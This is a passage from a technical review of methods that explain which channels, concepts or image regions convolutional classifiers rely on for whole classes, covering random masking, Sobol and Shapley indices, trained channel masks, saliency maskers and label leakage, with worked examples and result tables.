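The new values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the values for ordinary accuracy, where 1 would mean the same ranking. That figure is harder to interpret because the new measure subtracts clean accuracy, which automatically lowers the value of filters that matter for clean images. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how the measure is defined.

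Bau and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to AfI. They argue that attacks on their scene classifier can be understood as attacks on the units important for a class. The two findings are compatible if an attack suppresses important units but does so through a few vulnerable filters elsewhere in the network. Neither study used an occluder shared by a whole class. One could test which description fits AfI by removing the channels AfI ranks highest, running the network on clean photographs, and comparing the damage with that from removing the top channels by Shapley value.

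### Random masks on concepts

A list of important channels still needs interpretation, and one concept may involve many channels. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues therefore look for concepts in the activations first and then switch those concepts on and off.

They begin with images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not it is right, since using only correct predictions could hide biases. They cut random crops from the images, feed the crops to the network, and average each channel over its positions in a chosen layer. This gives a table *A* with one row per crop and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates the table as

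*A* ≈ *U* · *W*ᵀ.

Each column of *W* is a concept, stored as a pattern of activity across the channels. Each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in a crop. Neither table contains negative numbers, so a crop's activations are a sum of concepts, with nothing subtracted. For "chain saw", the concepts found in a ResNet-50 seemed to be the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Unlike TCAV and AfI, this method doesn't require anyone to collect pictures of the concepts beforehand, but a person still has to look at the crops and decide what each concept is.

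To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's coefficient by a separate random number between 0 and 1. They rebuild the activations from the altered coefficients, run them through the remaining layers, and record the output. After many repetitions, they calculate each concept's total Sobol index:

total Sobol index = average variance of the output when only this concept's mask varies / variance of the output when all the masks vary.

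The average in the numerator is over random settings of the other masks. An index of 0 means the concept never affects the output.

The substitute example shows how this handles redundancy. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the random masks for three concepts in the same score, 6 · max(*a*₁, *a*₂) + 2 · *a*₃. The variance of the score is 2.33 when all three masks vary and 1.2 on average when only *a*₁ varies, so the index of *a*₁ is 0.51. By symmetry, *a*₂ also gets 0.51, while *a*₃ gets 0.14. The pair therefore ranks first, without the use of a linear model. The indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction between *a*₁ and *a*₂ is included in the total index of each.

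Variance exaggerates differences, however. In the score 4 · *a*₁ + 2 · *a*₂, the first concept has twice the effect of the second but four times the index, 0.8 against 0.2. Variance also doesn't show the direction of an effect. In the score 2 · stripes − 2 · spots, both concepts get an index of 0.5, although stripes raise the score and spots lower it. Recording whether the output rises or falls when a concept's mask increases would show the sign.

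The indices also apply only to the rebuilt activations, so masking can't reveal a feature that the network uses but the factorization leaves out. Different factorizations can fit the same table about equally well, and an importance score for "jeans" means little if another run would have divided jeans between two concepts.

Fel and colleagues checked their ranking by removing concepts in order of importance and measuring the class's logit on more than 100,000 images. The logit fell faster when they ordered the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. The result also held for three other ways of extracting concepts. As with Shapley values, the test resembles the method that did better on it, since both reduce concepts' coefficients and measure the output.

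They also tested whether the concepts helped people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants who had seen only the class-level concepts correctly predicted about 85 per cent of its decisions between huskies and wolves on new images, compared with 62 per cent for people who had seen no explanations. The concepts didn't help with two similar species of fox, and neither did any other method they tried.

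*FACE* (2025), another method for extracting concepts, also ranks them by total Sobol index rather than TCAV. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) instead applies Sobol indices and Shapley values to changes in the input. It alters images in several ways at once and divides the resulting variance inside the network among the alterations.

### More features and fewer runs

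Random masking requires a lot of computation when there are many concepts. *FaCT* (2025) uses between 8,192 and 16,384 concepts shared by all classes, whereas CRAFT extracts a few for each class. CRAFT's estimator repeats its sampling scheme 32 times. Limits on computation restricted *FaCT* to four repetitions, which still required more than 32,000 masks per image, each with its own run of the network.

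*FaCT* instead reads each concept's contribution directly from a B-cos network, which is built so that its output can be broken down into contributions from its inputs. On 50 ImageNet classes with eight images each, removing concepts in order of these contributions lowered the logit faster than using the order given by Sobol indices. The small number of repetitions may have put the Sobol indices at a disadvantage, and the direct method requires a B-cos network.

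Large sets of features can also come from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to re-express activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablates such features in two ways, by suppressing the feature inside the network and by blurring the part of the photograph where it is most active. Blurring a random part of the same photograph serves as a control, because blurring almost any part would lower the network's confidence somewhat.

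For ordinary CNNs, gradients can be used to measure channel contributions with less computation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calculates the contribution of every channel in selected blocks of ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It uses integrated gradients, which raise the activations from a baseline to their actual values in small steps and add up each channel's effect at each step. Ten steps per image were enough for the study's standard method, while CHIP used 100 gated networks per image. The contributions add up to the output, and averaging them over the images of a class would give a class-level score.

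But integrated gradients can miss a substitute that random switching would find. Suppose *a*₁ is 1 and *a*₂ is 0.9 in the redundancy example, and all the features rise together from zero. *a*₁ is then larger than *a*₂ at every step, so *a*₁ gets all 6 points and *a*₂ gets none. The Shapley values are 3.3 and 2.7, because *a*₂ comes before *a*₁ in half of the random orders and adds 5.4 points.

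## Can a channel mask be trained for each class?

Random switching takes many runs because most on-off patterns provide little information on their own. An experimenter can instead search for an informative pattern by giving each channel a mask value, usually between 0 and 1, multiplying the channel's responses by that value, and adjusting the values by gradient descent. AfI trains its occluder in much the same way but applies it to the image rather than to channels inside the network.

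Some researchers fit a separate mask to each image and then combine the masks for a class, while others fit one mask to many images of the class at once.

### Averaging the masks of single images

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fitted masks to a middle layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels. For each image, they searched for the *a* channels that keep the class's logit as high as possible when the mask removes all the others. Let *A* be the layer's activations on the image, *m* the mask, and *g* the part of the network that turns these activations into the logit. They maximize

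*g*(*m* · *A*) − λ · *R*(*m*),

where *R*(*m*) penalizes masks that keep more or fewer than *a* channels.

To calculate the penalty *R*(*m*), the program sorts the mask values from smallest to largest, subtracts a list of 528 − *a* zeros followed by *a* ones, and adds up the squared differences. Suppose there are only four channels and *a* is 2. The mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) after sorting, and its penalty relative to (0, 0, 1, 1) is 0.22. The mask (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 1, even though its values add up to 2. The penalty therefore pushes each value towards 0 or 1, which a limit on the sum would not do.

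Fong and Vedaldi's earlier method for images, Meaningful Perturbations, weighs the class score against penalties on the mask's size and roughness. The mask depends on those weights, and there is no known way to tell which weights are right. In the newer method, λ only has to be large enough to enforce the number of channels, so it has little effect on which channels the mask keeps. Fong and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150 of 300 steps.

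They repeated the search for 21 values of *a*, from 1 to 528, and chose the smallest mask that brought the logit to at least its original value. In one published example, this took 25 channels.

The other 503 channels may still have contributed to the logit. Suppose four channels contribute 5, 4, 3 and −4 points, for a logit of 8. Keeping only the first two gives 9. The smallest sufficient mask therefore omits the third channel, even though it contributes 3 points, because removing the fourth adds 4.

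Fong and colleagues got a class-level result by averaging the masks of the class's 50 ImageNet validation images and taking the channel with the highest average as the most important. Since nearly all mask values are 0 or 1, a channel's average is roughly the share of images whose mask kept it. This doesn't show how much the logit depends on the channel. Images that need large masks also have more influence, because a mask that keeps 200 channels raises 40 times as many averages as a mask that keeps 5.

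Substitutes also distort the average. In the earlier example with the score 6 · max(*a*₁, *a*₂) + 2 · *a*₃, the smallest mask that preserves the full score keeps *a*₃ and only the stronger of the substitutes *a*₁ and *a*₂. If each substitute is stronger on half the images, the average mask is (0.5, 0.5, 1), and *a*₃, the least valuable feature, again ranks first.

The published evidence for the class averages covers two channels. For each, Fong and colleagues show a synthesized image and photographs that activate the channel, and they describe the synthesized images as highly class-specific. They did not test whether removing a class's top-ranked channels makes the network worse at recognizing that class.

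### Routing gates

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, also fitted a mask to each image, but theirs covered all the convolutional layers of VGG-16 at once. They called the mask values gates, and minimized

cross-entropy between the original and gated probabilities + 0.05 · sum of the gates.

The cross-entropy is lowest when the gated network gives every class the same probability as the original network. The network's weights stay fixed. The method doesn't use the true label, so on a misclassified image the gates preserve the mistake. The gates start at 1 and can take any value from 0 to 10, so they can amplify a channel as well as suppress it. After 30 steps, the method picks the gate values with the lowest loss among those that left the predicted class unchanged.

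On ImageNet's validation images, the gates kept an average of 13.5 per cent of the channels. When Wang, Su and colleagues instead removed channels step by step, starting with those that had the smallest weights or the weakest activations, the prediction changed with about 89 per cent of the channels still in place.

They define a channel as critical if setting it to zero would severely damage the network's performance. But their objective selects channels that are enough to reproduce the prediction, so they tested removal separately by switching off critical channels in the full network. Removing the 1 per cent of each image's critical channels with the largest gates, five or six of the network's roughly 4,000 channels, lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points. They don't report a comparison with random channels, but Ghorbani and Zou found that removing 20 random filters left another network's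 accuracy unchanged, which suggests that such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gates also differed within a class. When Wang, Su and colleagues grouped pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, by their gates, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding the fish. An average of the gates over the class would mix the two patterns and might describe neither well.

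#### Units that were inactive to begin with

A search for the smallest group that preserves the output can also select units that played no part in the original prediction. Suppose one unit, *u*, suppresses another, *v*, in a later layer:

*v* = max(0, 2 − 3 · *u*), and class score = 2 · *u* + *v*.

When *u* is 1 on an image, *v* is 0 and the score is 2. If we remove *u*, *v* rises to 2 and the score stays at 2. Keeping only *v* therefore preserves the score as well as keeping only *u*, even though *v* was inactive before we removed *u*.

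In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues looked for this problem in VGG-16, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They first built a pruning method designed to produce the problem. At each step, the method removed the least important active unit, which gave inactive units a chance to switch on. When 10 per cent of the network's units remained, about 69 per cent of those had originally been inactive. This shows that the objective allows such solutions, but not how often an ordinary method would find them.

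The figure was about 8 per cent for routing gates that started at 1, as in the original method, and higher for gates that started at random values. Khakzar and colleagues also synthesized images that maximized the class score using only the selected units. For a photograph of figs, the units selected by most of the pruning methods produced something close to noise. The gates that started at 1 were an exception, and the units they selected overlapped substantially with those chosen by their contribution to the score. So the problem seems modest for routing gates as published, but it depends on the gates' starting values, which Wang, Su and colleagues didn't discuss.

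Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting units by contribution instead. One of their two measures multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the score, so an inactive unit always gets zero. Fong and colleagues' masks avoid the problem differently. They multiply the activations of a single layer after the network has computed them, so a channel that was zero stays zero whatever its mask value.

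### Sufficient and necessary features

A group of features is sufficient if the network still predicts the class with only that group present. It is necessary if removing the group stops the network from predicting the class. Suppose the network predicts "zebra" whenever a score is above 3, and the striped flank and striped neck each have strength 1. The table compares a score that needs only one of these features with a score that needs both.

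| Score | Smallest sufficient group | Smallest necessary group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 · max(flank, neck) | flank alone, or neck alone | flank and neck together |
| 6 · min(flank, neck) | flank and neck together | flank alone, or neck alone |

A mask trained to keep the prediction with as few features as possible finds both features when the network needs them together (second row), but only one when either is enough (first row). A mask trained to stop the prediction by removing as few features as possible does the opposite. AfI's occluder is of the second kind because it is the smallest disturbance that changes the label, so AfI can miss one of two features that a network needs together.

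For masks on images, Fong and colleagues describe a combined objective that handles both cases by maximizing the score with only the selected features present minus the score with only the other features present. In either row of the table, selecting the flank and the neck gives 6 − 0 = 6. Selecting just one gives 6 − 6 = 0 in the first row and 0 − 0 = 0 in the second. Maximizing the combined objective therefore selects both features in each row, as long as the penalty for each selected feature is below 3. Their published channel masks use only the version that keeps the score high.

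### One mask for a whole class

The most direct way to get a class-level mask is to fit a single mask to many images while leaving the network's weights unchanged. In *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, Wang, Hu and Su (2019) did this for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, placing gates on the channels of several layers. They converted the class's logit to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the image belongs to the class. They then trained the gates to keep this number close to its original value, with an l1 penalty to close as many gates as possible.

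The training set for each class contained 1,000 of its own images and 1,000 from other classes. The images from other classes are essential because a mask fitted only to zebras could keep a few channels that raise the zebra logit on almost any photograph and remove everything that supports other classes. The masked network would then match the original network's answer on every zebra image, but it would also classify every image of a violin as a zebra.

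In *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues fitted each class's mask only to images of that class. When each image passed through the mask for its own class, VGG16's average accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.6 to 99.9 per cent. This alone is weak evidence that the masks contain the features of their classes because, as Hu and colleagues note, a masked network can output its class whatever image it receives. They designed a further test using images assembled from several classes.

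The rest of their objective doesn't favour any particular channel either. For a channel with response *r* and mask value μ, it adds

β · (μ · *r*)² + (*r* − μ · *r*)².

The first term penalizes the channel for passing on its response, and the second penalizes any change to that response. For every nonzero *r*, the sum is smallest when μ = 1 / (1 + β). These terms alone would therefore move every active channel towards the same mask value. Any lasting difference between channels must come from the classification part of the objective or from the random starting values. Hu and colleagues run only 20 steps and then keep the channels whose mask value is above 0.5. If a channel is inactive on all of the class's images, its mask value stays at its random starting value, which determines whether the mask keeps the channel.

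Wang, Hu and Su's masks have a better basis, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Masks for similar classes resembled each other, with robin, goldfinch and snowbird in one group and French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog in another. Another group contained airliner, lighthouse and boathouse, which look different but often appear against sky or water. The masks may have kept background features, though nobody has checked.

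They also located objects using heatmaps computed from the masked networks instead of the full ones. The masks lowered the localization error in 16 of 18 combinations of network and heatmap method. With Grad-CAM, the error fell from 49.2 to 46.9 per cent for VGG16 but rose from 42.6 to 45.1 per cent for ResNet50. Wang, Hu and Su say that the masked networks classify about as well as the full ones, but they give no accuracy figures. They also don't test the effect of removing a class's selected channels from the full network.

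#### How well does a simple ranking do?

A trained mask should at least outperform a ranking that needs no training. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) ranked filters for each class by multiplying each filter's average activation on the class by a measure of how strongly the class's logit responds to that filter. They kept only the top 10 per cent of filters for the class in the last six convolutional layers of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. They also set the output layer's biases to zero, but did not retrain the network.

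The selected filters are nearly enough to recognize a class, but not to reject images from other classes. The reduced networks accepted 98.6 per cent of images from their own class and 11.0 per cent of images from other classes. Given 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, such a network would accept about 99 of the 100 images from its own class and about 99 of the 900 others, so about half of the images it accepted would be from other classes.

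Two studies from 2026 also leave the network unchanged and rank channels instead of training a mask. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, described in the previous section, identifies groups of channels whose contributions rise and fall together and selects the groups most active on dogs. The necessity test removed these channels from several intermediate layers, which stopped the network from recognizing dogs but had little effect on other classes. The sufficiency test kept only these channels, which preserved the recognition of dogs but reduced accuracy on all other classes to nearly zero. The necessity test provides stronger evidence, since a network that labelled every picture as a dog would also pass the sufficiency test.

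*Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) ranks the 1,152 channels of a network for medical scans by how well each one separates scans with a given finding from scans without it. The table shows the average score over 18 findings for different numbers of channels, tested on 1,564 scans. The score is the probability that a scan with the finding ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

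| Channels used per finding | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.752 |
| 10 | 0.798 |
| 50 | 0.804 |
| all 1,152 | 0.793 |

Ten channels are therefore enough to detect a typical finding as well as the full set does. The remaining channels might do nearly as well, so the table can't show that those ten are necessary.

#### Shared masks on the input

A class mask can act on the input itself if the parts of the input correspond from one example to the next. Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025), in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, did this for internet traffic recorded as sequences of bytes. Their method, Traffic-Explainer, trains one mask for all the sequences that a fixed classifier assigns to a class, such as "chat". Training maximizes the probability of the class and penalizes the mask only if its values add up to more than a set limit.

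In the formula, each mask value belongs to a position in the sequence. For byte data, however, the experiments used 257 mask values, one for each possible byte and one for padding. Either choice works if each mask value refers to the same thing in every sequence.

Ponraj and colleagues tested separately whether the bytes selected by a mask were sufficient for the classifier's prediction and whether they were necessary. On one set of traffic sent through virtual private networks, keeping only the top 10 per cent of bytes in the class-wide mask left 98.7 per cent of predictions unchanged. Removing those bytes changed 75.2 per cent of predictions, so for about a quarter of the sequences the remaining bytes were also enough. Masks fitted to individual sequences did equally well on sufficiency but better on necessity, as removing the bytes they selected changed 84.1 per cent of predictions.

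### Training the mask and the network together

*Carrying out CNN Channel Pruning in a White Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces White-Box, a method for making networks smaller. The method gives each layer a table of learned values, with one row per class and one column per channel. During training, each image's true label selects a row, and the network multiplies each channel by its value in that row. If a channel helps the network recognize zebras, training should keep its value in the zebra row high.

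The objective adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss. For each channel, the penalty is the square root of the sum of the channel's squared values over all classes. A channel with values of 3 and 4 for two classes has a penalty of 5, the same as a channel with values of 5 and 0. The penalty therefore shrinks the values of channels that help no class, but it doesn't favor channels that matter to only one class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose it over an l1 penalty to measure contributions without forcing values to exactly zero.

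Selecting a row by the true label reveals that label to the network, which can then learn to recognize the active row instead of what is in the picture. In one test without any safeguard, training converged after one pass through the data. To keep the network from relying on the label, White-Box adds all the other rows to the selected one, each multiplied by a random number. In CIFAR-10, when every mask value is still at its initial 1, each channel's multiplier is 1 plus the sum of nine random numbers, and that sum has a standard deviation of 3. Because the rows are mixed, the zebra row also affects training on horses and trucks, so its values don't purely reflect what the network needs for zebras.

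After training, White-Box adds up each channel's values over all classes and removes the channels with the lowest totals until the network is small enough. The table compares variants of the method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested on ResNet-56 and CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy after training the smaller network further.

| Version | Computation removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
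| White-Box | 55.6% | +0.28 points |
| one value per channel for all classes | 53.3% | −1.43 points |
| no random mixing of rows | 54.7% | −2.12 points |
| l1 penalty | 55.2% | −0.89 points |

Separate values for each class help with pruning, but adding them up favours channels that are useful to many classes. A channel with a value of 1 for zebras and 0 for nine other classes totals 1, whereas a channel with 0.2 for all ten totals 2. White-Box would remove the first channel before the second, even if the network could not recognize zebras without it.

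The table has a more basic problem as an explanation. White-Box trains the network's weights along with the mask, so the mask describes the altered network, not the original. If a channel's mask value is low, training could shift its function to other channels. The size of a mask value is also partly arbitrary. Doubling a filter's weights and halving its mask values leaves the output unchanged but lowers the penalty on the mask. A separate penalty on large weights counteracts this, but the final mask values still depend on how training balanced the two penalties. These problems didn't matter for Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who wanted a smaller network, not an explanation of the old one. Freezing the weights, as Wang, Hu and Su did, avoids both problems.

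Some researchers change the network to make it easier to explain. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, trained networks in which each filter of the last convolutional layer serves one class or a few. They also used a table of gates selected by the true label, and they required every filter to have a gate value of 1 for at least one class. For CIFAR-10, the gates were active in one of every three epochs, and the network trained normally in the others. The finished network runs without gates, so it doesn't need the label.

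Training with the gates had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 scored 91.9 per cent with the gates and 91.7 per cent without them. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 scored 67.8 per cent with them and 69.8 per cent without.

Liang and colleagues then removed the filters whose gate value for "plane" was above 0.5, to test whether the specially trained network needed them. It could no longer recognize planes. An ordinary network still recognized planes after losing the 10 per cent of its filters that were most active on them. This suggests that an ordinary network spreads the evidence for a class over more filters, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because activation is a poor guide to which filters matter. When Bau and colleagues chose channels by the effect of removing them, an ordinary network almost stopped recognizing ski resorts.

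## Can one network learn to mask the images of every class?

Each mask in the previous section fits one image or one class, so every new image or class needs a new search. A masker is a second network, trained once on a large set of images, that produces a pixel mask for any new image in a single pass. The masker in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) handles more than a hundred images a second, whereas fitting a mask to one image usually takes more than a hundred steps.

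The masker uses the same weights for every image, but each mask still explains only one prediction on one image. Dabkowski and Gal considered the shared weights an advantage, because a mask fitted to a single image tends to overfit that image instead of capturing the classifier's general behaviour. The shared weights might therefore encode some information about whole classes.

### The training loss

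Dabkowski and Gal keep the classifier's weights fixed and train only the masker. For an image *x*, a mask *M* and some filler *a*, such as a blurred copy of the image, they create two versions of the picture:

- kept = *M* · *x* + (1 − *M*) · *a*
- removed = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *a*.

If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives the class, the masker minimizes

−log *p*(kept) + 5 · *p*(removed)^0.3 + 0.001 · mean(*M*) + 10 · roughness(*M*).

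The first term is small when the classifier recognizes the class from the kept part alone, and the second is small when it fails to recognize the class from the rest of the image. The exponent of 0.3 keeps the second term sensitive to changes at low probabilities. Lowering *p*(removed) from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the term by 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent. The third term grows with the mask's area. The last term favours smooth masks by penalizing roughness, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values. The published weights presumably apply to rescaled terms, because otherwise a sharp edge ten pixels long would add 100 to the total, while keeping the whole image would add 0.001.

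An invented example with simpler weights shows why the first three terms are all necessary. Suppose a striped flank or a striped neck is enough for the network to predict "zebra", and the loss is −log *p*(kept) + 2 · *p*(removed) + area.

| What the mask keeps | *p*(kept) | *p*(removed) | Area | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0 | 8.87 |
| flank | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 2.10 |
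| flank and neck | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| whole image | 0.98 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.02 |

The best mask keeps both striped parts. Without the second term, a mask that keeps only the flank would score best, by 0.20 to 0.28, and the neck would look irrelevant. If the area term were removed instead, the best mask would keep the whole image.

The roughness term is included because a mask can also fool the classifier without covering the object. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a picture of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stops the classifier from recognizing the cat. They also vary the filler at random, using a blurred copy half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise, so that the masker can't adapt to one kind. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a stricter method that chooses the filler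 by attacking the classifier, so the kept part has to support the prediction even against the most harmful small changes to the rest.

### Giving the masker a class

Dabkowski and Gal's masker takes a class as a second input, so it can produce separate masks for "desk" and "cat" from the same photograph. The masker stores a learned list of numbers for each class. It compares the requested class's list with the image's features at each location and suppresses locations that don't match.

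At first the masker ignored the requested class and always marked the dominant object, because in training the requested class was always the correct one. So Dabkowski and Gal requested a wrong class 30 per cent of the time, and in those cases penalised only the mask's area. The best mask for a wrong class was then an empty one, so the masker had to take the class into account.

They tested how well the masks located objects, as Cui and colleagues did with CHIP. For GoogLeNet, the boxes drawn around the masks were wrong on 36.9 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 43.1 per cent for masks fitted to each image separately and 46.3 per cent for a fixed box in the centre. Here too, locating objects well doesn't establish that the masks show the features the network relies on.

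### One classifier or many

Two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different evidence. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, give the extreme example of a dataset in which every image contains the same picture twice, side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, and a masker trained with either classifier would mark only half the evidence.

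Żołna and colleagues wanted masks that cover all the evidence any classifier could use, so they kept training the classifier along with the masker. The classifier trains on both the original images and the images with the masked part removed, so it learns to use any evidence left outside the mask. At each step, the masker trains against either the current classifier or an earlier version of it. The masker maximizes the entropy of the classifier's output on the image with the masked part removed, minus a penalty on the mask's size. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable. They preferred entropy to a low probability for the correct class because a masker can lower that probability by making one breed of dog look like another.

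The localization error was 36.1 per cent with the changing classifier and 53.5 per cent with a fixed one. A further test suggests why. The researchers filled in the removed regions from the surrounding pixels and showed the results to a large set of other classifiers. With masks from the fixed-classifier version, the filling greatly increased the classifiers' accuracy, so those masks had left much of the evidence in place. With masks from the changing-classifier version, it didn't improve accuracy.

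However, these masks show what is informative in the images rather than what a particular network uses. This is especially clear from a test in which Żołna and colleagues trained the masker and the classifier on 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On three groups of unseen classes, the localization error was 38 to 40 per cent, compared with 36 to 39 per cent when training included all classes. Since the masker can outline animals that neither network saw in training, it must have learned something general about where objects are. Its mask for a zebra is therefore weak evidence about how a classifier recognizes zebras.

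In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) tested which parts of the method matter. Like Żołna and colleagues, they did not give the masker a class as input, so it produces one mask per image. The table shows localization errors on 50,000 images they set aside from ImageNet's training set.

| What the masker's objective rewards | Fixed classifier | Changing classifiers |
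|---|---|---|
| recognition of the kept part | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| uncertainty about the removed part | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| both | 35.7% | 33.4% |

Changing classifiers helped a lot when the objective tested only the removed part of the image, but not when it tested only the kept part. With both tests, the fixed classifier came within 2.3 points of the changing ones. This matters for interpretation because only the fixed version explains a particular network. Phang and colleagues warn that the version with changing classifiers may be inadequate for that purpose.

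Most other refinements made little difference. Filling the hidden regions with realistic content from a generative network didn't improve localization. A masker that used only the last two of the classifier's five groups of layers did about as well as one that used all five, while one that used only the first group did much worse. With only ten training images per class, the error on ImageNet's validation images was 38.5 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent after full training. The masker was very small and had access to the classifier's internal activations, so it probably had little to learn beyond how to combine them.

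### A separate mask for every class

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) built a masker that outputs a mask for every class at once. They trained it for a frozen VGG-16 that recognizes the 20 object classes in VOC-2007, whose photographs often show several objects.

During training, the method merges the masks of all classes present in the photograph by taking the largest value at each pixel, and separately merges those of the absent classes in the same way. The classifier should recognize the right classes from the part of the image that the first merged mask reveals and be as uncertain as possible about the part it hides. The area penalty applies to both merged masks, which pushes the masks of absent classes towards zero. Another penalty keeps the mask of each present class between a minimum and a maximum size. The true labels determine which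 classes count as present, so on a misclassified image the masks show evidence for the correct class rather than the one the classifier predicted.

Stalder and colleagues then tested whether the masks were specific to their classes. They applied masks to test photographs of a given class, using either that class's mask or another's, and measured the probability that VGG-16 assigned to the class in the photograph.

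| Class in the photograph | No mask | Bottle mask | Car mask | Cat mask | Dog mask | Person mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 20.6% | **15.3%** | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Car | 70.5% | 6.7% | **62.9%** | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Cat | 72.8% | 6.1% | 6.2% | **60.6%** | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Dog | 58.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.9% | **57.6%** | 4.6% |
| Person | 69.4% | 8.9% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% | **71.0%** |

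The mask for a class preserves most of that class's probability, and masks for other classes reduce it to between 3 and 9 per cent. When Stalder and colleagues trained their own architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the masks were much less specific to each class. VGG-16 gave "dog" a probability of 61.2 per cent under the dog mask and 57.6 per cent under the cat mask.

The low values don't show that VGG-16 uses different features for different classes. Most photographs of cats contain no car, and training rewards an empty car mask on such photographs, so the classifier probably saw an almost blank image. A completely uncertain classifier would give each of the 20 classes 5 per cent. To find out whether cats and dogs share features, one would have to look at what the masks keep when the animals are present.

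Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025), in *P-TAME*, scaled this design to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their masker uses the features of a small auxiliary network, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the classifier it explains. They still call the resulting maps local explanations.

Their loss rewards recognition of the kept part and penalizes area and roughness, but it has no term for recognition of the removed part. When only the most important half of the pixels remained, the confidence of a vision transformer fell by 19.6 per cent on average with P-TAME and 40.7 per cent with Grad-CAM. But when Ntrougkas and colleagues removed the most important pixels in steps, 33.9 per cent of predictions stayed the same on average with P-TAME, compared with 27.7 per cent with Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM was better at finding pixels the classifier needed. They attribute most of P-TAME's mixed results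 on such tests to its higher resolution, which makes the pixels harder to rank, but the missing term could be another reason.

### When the mask gives away the answer

Some researchers train a new classifier together with the masker and reward both when the classifier predicts correctly from the masked image. This allows leakage, in which the classifier infers the class from the shape or position of the mask.

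In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, a method of this kind, on handwritten digits and let the masker keep only one pixel of each image. The classifier still reached 96.0 per cent accuracy. One pixel's value isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but the masker recognizes the digit and keeps a pixel at a position that stands for it, and the classifier learns this code. Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective favours such codes. If the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of pixels keeps at most one pixel.

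To detect leakage, they trained a separate classifier on images with random pixels hidden, so the pattern of hidden pixels carried no information about the digit. They then gave this classifier the masked images from each method.

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own classifier | Accuracy of the separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

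L2X and INVASE both train the masker and classifier together. L2X's masks are almost useless to a classifier that hasn't learned the code in them. Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the masker against a classifier that learns only from random masks. Two radiologists ranked the methods' explanations of chest X-rays showing normal and enlarged hearts. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the other methods' average ranks were between 2.29 and 3.57.

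Leakage can also leave an important feature out of an explanation that otherwise looks sensible. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. The masker can hide the temperature on every warm day by setting it to zero, and the classifier learns that zero means "warm". The predictions stay accurate, but the explanation omits the temperature on warm days. In artificial data where a feature acted as a switch, as temperature does here, and had two equally likely settings, INVASE marked that feature as important in only about 51 per cent of cases.

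*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) formally defines a masker as having no label leakage if learning which features it chose doesn't change the probability of the label. L2X clearly fails this test, because the position of the pixel it keeps almost determines the digit.

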